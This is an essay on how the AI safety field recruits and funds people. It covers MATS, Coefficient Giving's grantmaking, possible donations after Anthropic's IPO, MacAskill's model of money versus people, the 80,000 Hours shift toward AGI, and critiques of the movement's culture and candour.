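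Hobbhahn says the grant removed his excuses. He had worried about money and giving up a stable career, and he was encouraged that someone else thought he was worth betting on. He is certain that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, where he developed his research agenda and found his first colleagues. He also credits his mentor, Evan Hubinger, and the philanthropists who provided the starting capital.

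If the grant, MATS, the starting capital and Hobbhahn himself were all necessary, the counterfactual impact of each was the whole of Apollo, and the Shapley value of each was a quarter of it. The counterfactual impact should be smaller if another researcher would have noticed the same gap a year or two later. MATS would then have made this kind of testing happen sooner, which is still worth a lot when AI is advancing quickly.

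Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, went from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter to AI risk while doing a physics doctorate in Queensland. Two research institutes turned him down before he joined the MATS pilot. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, he ranked seven influences. His university's effective altruism group, which he had helped to run, came first, and *The Precipice* came second. Icecone, a 2022 workshop that flew him from Australia to California and introduced him to researchers and funders, came third. One of his failed applications came sixth, because it introduced him to new ideas, and the research phase of MATS came last.

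Kidd's history is a best case for the multiplier argument. Whoever persuaded Icecone's organisers to invite him contributed to the career of someone who has since helped hundreds of other people into research. But most workshop guests don't go on to run a large fellowship, and organisers can't tell in advance which ones will.

Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, makes a more modest and more believable claim. She thinks having friends at Oxford who already cared about AI safety may have made her take it seriously about six months sooner. It also led her to a summer fellowship, so the full effect may have been larger.

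### How Coefficient Giving spends its field-building money

Bergal acted on the multiplier argument when she gave up technical grantmaking for capacity-building. Her team is one of three at Coefficient Giving that work on AI risk and has a third of the staff. The team gave away about $150 million in 2025, roughly 15% of Coefficient Giving's spending that year. Besides MATS and the other programmes already mentioned, its largest grantees include the Centre for Effective Altruism and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

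The team now wants to fund videos and writing that reach new audiences, retreats where students meet professionals, and introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics. It would also like more events where people who disagree about AI can talk, and programmes in the San Francisco area for mid-career professionals.

$150 million would pay 750 researchers $200,000 each for a year, more than the 600 or so technical staff in McAleese's count. If the same money went to programmes that added 150 people for five years each, the field would also gain 750 years of work. But someone would still have to pay the recruits, which would raise the total cost of each year of work to $400,000. A funder who can find 750 good researchers in need of a salary should therefore hire them, and spend the money on programmes only if it can't find them.

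### Anthropic's donors

That second situation may soon become much more common. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at that price. In March, when Anthropic's latest valuation was $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had estimated the same promise to be worth $37.8 billion.

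Other money could come from the company and its 5,300 employees. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays an estimate by TechCrunch, which has three parts:

| Source | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which receives 5% of the company's shares | $80 billion |
| Shares that employees have pledged to charity | $23 billion |
| Shares that Anthropic will add to match those pledges | $53 billion |
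| Total | $156 billion |

These three parts already add up to the total, so most or all of what the founders promised seems to come on top of it. But the estimate assumes a price of about $95 a share. At the offer price of $83, the same shares would be worth $136 billion, and within a week they were trading below the offer price, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reported. It adds that the founders' promises are voluntary and that they can withdraw them.

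Little of this money will reach charities immediately, because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

Not all of it will go to AI safety, either. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Charities for animals and for people in extreme poverty are also preparing for donations. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees will favour effective altruist and AI safety organisations, and more than 60 current and former staff have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. If a tenth of the employees' pledges and the matching shares went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $760 million a year. That is nearly as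 much as Coefficient Giving's staff expected to direct from Good Ventures to AI in 2026.

### Why more money makes people scarcer

To describe how money and people combine, MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, borrows a formula that economists use for a country's output:

good done = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α)

*K* is the money available and *L* is the number of people doing the work. *A* is how well the movement uses both, which depends on its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α measures the importance of money relative to people, and MacAskill thinks it is below 0.5 for work on existential risk.

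Suppose α is 0.3 and the money grows tenfold while the number of people stays the same. The total good done only doubles. One more person adds twice as much good as before and one more dollar adds a fifth as much, so a person is worth ten times as many dollars as before. Someone who was undecided between doing research and working as a trader to donate should now clearly prefer research, if they are any good at it.

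MacAskill suspects that money is an even poorer substitute for people than this formula implies. In the extreme case, a field with 1,000 workers who each need $200,000 a year can use at most $200 million a year. It therefore makes sense to recruit before the new donations arrive.

The same reasoning implies that existing donors should give sooner. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, argued in December 2025 that donors do more good by giving now if a lot of money will reach their favourite charities next year. KSL quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, saying that the organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wants "to spend faster in response to these trends".

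MacAskill reaches a different conclusion from Bergal. He agrees that people are scarcer than money for now, but expects fellowships to keep growing quickly and AI systems to take over some of the jobs. Recruitment also takes years to produce results, which may be too long if timelines are short. He therefore thinks it is currently more valuable to improve *A* than to bring in more money or people. One way to do this, he suggests, is to get people to change their plans faster as AI changes the world.

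In MacAskill's formula, raising *A* by 10% always raises the total by 10%, so the same increase is worth more when the movement is larger. But it is hard to know whether anyone has raised *A*. A fellowship can count its graduates, but MacAskill concedes that measurements don't help much with culture. People can therefore easily think they are improving the culture when they aren't.

### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

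80,000 Hours had long ranked AI first among the world's problems but still advised on many others. In March 2025 it announced it would put its new effort into artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task about as well as a human expert. Its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons. AGI by 2030 had come to seem plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms for AI were still unsettled, so people had a chance to influence them. And 80,000 Hours thought it was well placed to help people do so.

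It planned to learn more about the risks, explain them to more people, and headhunt more for important jobs. It also said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and less to build effective altruism in general. Old articles would stay online, and the job board would keep listing other jobs but hold them to a higher bar.

The organisation was applying its own advice about comparative advantage and timelines. Its writers and researchers had too little time to cover AI well, so every article about another problem delayed one about AI. The job board could list other jobs with almost no effect on its AI listings, so it changed less.

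In July 2025 the organisation launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, whose first long video told the story of *AI 2027*. Bergal also interviewed the host, Aric Floyd. He had not trained as a researcher or policy expert, but he had acted in film and television, and someone at 80,000 Hours had enjoyed working with him at a programme for teenagers. He had also been to Icecone, where he recalls the organisers spending an almost absurd amount on each guest. He took this as a sign that they really thought he should work on the problem.

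A commenter on MacAskill's essay said the video had 7 million views. If each view were a different person and one in 100,000 moved into AI safety because of it, the video would have added 70 people to the field, or seven at a rate of one in a million. Nobody has measured the real number, but even seven would compare well with many fellowships, unless the video also put people off.

### MacAskill's third way

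MacAskill wrote his essay because he thought effective altruists were drawing the wrong conclusions from the rise of AI safety. Some, especially people heavily involved in AI safety, thought the movement had done its job and could fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and charitable giving. MacAskill wants the movement to help society handle the arrival of AGI, including problems that AI safety groups usually neglect, such as the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, the moral status of AI systems, the character that developers give them, and the governance of space.

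MacAskill thinks about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on new problems such as AI-enabled coups for now, and 30% or more later, because these problems are neglected. AI safety researchers can train through MATS and other fellowships, and he says some employers offer new researchers around $1 million a year including shares. Someone who wants to work on AI-enabled coups has almost no training programmes to apply to. MacAskill admits that this is also the main objection to his plan, since most people will have to do something else first if there are no organisations to employ them.

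MacAskill makes a related argument about students. A typical member of a university group is 20 and, by his estimate, needs three years to start contributing to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would begin in 2028. That is too late in the scenarios where AI arrives soonest, which are also the ones where extra safety researchers matter most. Work on democracy or the rights of AI systems would still matter after AI arrives. The argument depends heavily on the three-year estimate, and people who replied to Bergal's post had seen students do useful safety work within a year. If those students are typical, MacAskill's case for moving students into other work is much weaker.

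One commenter complained that MacAskill judges the movement by its ideas rather than its results. GiveWell, for instance, had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Another commenter had spent years organising effective altruists at Northwestern University and felt that a job at Jane Street would have earned them more respect. If that feeling is common, it may help explain why Bergal finds so few people willing to do field-building.

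### What other causes lost

Some people criticised 80,000 Hours's turn to AI. In *80 000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described newcomer thought the decision might be right but disliked how little say the community had in it. Another critic said that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the search for the best causes finished. Koehler replied for the organisation that people and organisations have always had to aim at intermediate goals in order to do good.

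Effective altruists who work on other problems also say the movement now does less for them. They say that conferences are full of people who can't help with their work, and that there are fewer small grants and fellowships than five years ago. Some followed the movement's advice a decade ago, took doctorates in other fields, and don't want to start again.

The largest budgets have not shrunk. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. But this doesn't help a philosopher looking for a small research grant, so individuals can be right that their own funding opportunities have shrunk.

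The complaint about people and attention is stronger, and 80,000 Hours concedes it. The organisation expects its decision to make other problems more neglected, and recommends groups such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers to people who want to work on them. By its own reasoning, an extra person is more valuable where a problem is neglected, so the case for working on other problems gets stronger as more people follow its advice.

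Newcomers are also less likely to compare causes. Bergal thinks many more of the people now doing important safety work came through effective altruism before 2023, and that it has since become more common to discover AI safety directly. The change is partly deliberate. In June 2022 Claire Zabel urged people who recruit for work on existential risk to talk more about the risks themselves and less about effective altruism. The FTX scandal and the excitement about AI then reinforced the change, which MacAskill now thinks has gone too far.

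### Ahmed's study of the field's culture

Researchers outside the movement have begun to study how it recruits and persuades. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how people in AI safety build and maintain their community through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge.

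"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" concludes that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community with common values and methods, where recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides on a career in AI risk, and goes to work for a company that builds language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums that shaped the decision. Gabriel Wu took a similar path from Harvard's AI safety club to OpenAI. It began when he arrived at the university, received a copy of *The Precipice* and joined a weekly dinner about existential risk.

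The study describes this community well, but it can't show that the community is unusually closed, because the team chose not to examine others in depth. Economists and physicists also learn from people who share their assumptions, and then teach the next generation. An account of how people came to believe something also doesn't show that they are wrong. The researchers wrote when Bankman-Fried's money was a recent influence, and before other sources had contributed so much to the field's growth. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study for a culture that "drives much of today's research and policymaking", but four sites can't support a claim that broad.

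### Shared assumptions and weak checks

Critics worry that a community like this stops noticing its own assumptions. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to longtermism and to the habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable, and quotes MacAskill as an example. He could reply that his essay allows a reasonable chance that AI won't surpass humans within ten years, and says the case for his plan requires only ordinary concern for future generations. 80,000 Hours likewise calls AGI by 2030 far from guaranteed. These are good answers to the charge of certainty, but an organisation that has stopped researching other careers will be slow to notice if its bet was wrong.

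The definition of the field may carry assumptions too. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on biased hiring software. They argue that people in the field often think and talk about AI safety in ways that conflict with this view. Catastrophic risks do need their own specialists, as a defender of the narrower use could say, but that doesn't explain why only those specialists' work should be called AI safety.

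Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides a little evidence of one such loss. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations openly. Only one person coded the papers, and with such a small sample, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also did not compare alignment with other young fields, where replication may be just as rare.

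The concentration of funding makes independent criticism harder. Coefficient Giving pays for much of the training, career advice and shared office space in AI safety, and is also the main funder of Transformer, which reports on the field. A young researcher who thinks the funder's priorities are mistaken may hesitate to say so. Anthropic's money would add donors, but many of them would be former employees of Anthropic, whose conduct safety groups ought to scrutinise. Berger replies that there is plenty of room for other organisations and that he doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Its main backers, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, have moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they won't profit personally. That deals with one conflict of interest, but a small number of people still make the decisions.

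### Institutions, candour and treating people as means

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in "Effective Altruism and Its Critics" (2017) that the movement's methods favour benefits it can measure and attribute, so it tends to neglect justice and changes to political institutions. Brian Berkey replied in "The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism" (2018) that the movement's principles don't rule out such changes, and that effective altruists should pursue institutional reform if it would do the most good.

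AI safety partly answers Gabriel's complaint, since hundreds of people in the field work on policy and advocacy, where results are very hard to measure. But Berkey's defence is about principles, and Gabriel also objects to what people do in practice. MacAskill lists preserving democracy and preventing coups among neglected problems. If he is right that almost nobody is training people to work on them, effective altruists have been slow to take up some of the most important institutional questions about AI.

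In a 2023 paper on the movement's "strategic ambiguity", Mollie Gleiberman, a social scientist at the University of Antwerp, argued that from the start effective altruists talked to the public and new recruits about global poverty, while the core of the movement cared about AI and the far future. 80,000 Hours, though, has published its ranking of problems, with AI at the top, since 2016. But people inside the movement have made similar criticisms. MacAskill has the impression that its communications staff want to play down AI, and thinks they should stop. In an anonymous interview with 80,000 Hours, one insider warned that if nearly all the leaders are preparing for AI to arrive soon, most public outreach will end up being "quite deceptive".

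Candour matters because it affects whether recruiters are using the people they recruit. Leif Wenar, in "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" (2024), accused the movement of intervening in poor people's lives without being accountable to them. Students are in a much better position than those people, since they can ignore a recruiter. But someone who sees a student mainly as 40 years of possible safety research may give advice that suits the field better than the student.

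Another person in the anonymous interviews said that people can feel they are "basically worth nothing" unless they work for one of a handful of organisations focused on AI arriving soon. This person wanted a schoolteacher who gives a tenth of her income to charity to feel admired. Field-builders can reply that they aren't trying to recruit everyone. 80,000 Hours still says that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI, and Kairos has tried to word its rejection emails so that applicants who would do better elsewhere consider other options, without discouraging those who should try again.

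Wu was grateful for the attention. Older students at Harvard kept reminding him to apply for things, and he felt they believed in him and didn't want him to get lost. A recruiter who explains what she hopes a student will do, and why, leaves the student free to refuse. She can also show that her interest in the student is real by helping him just as willingly if he decides to become a doctor.
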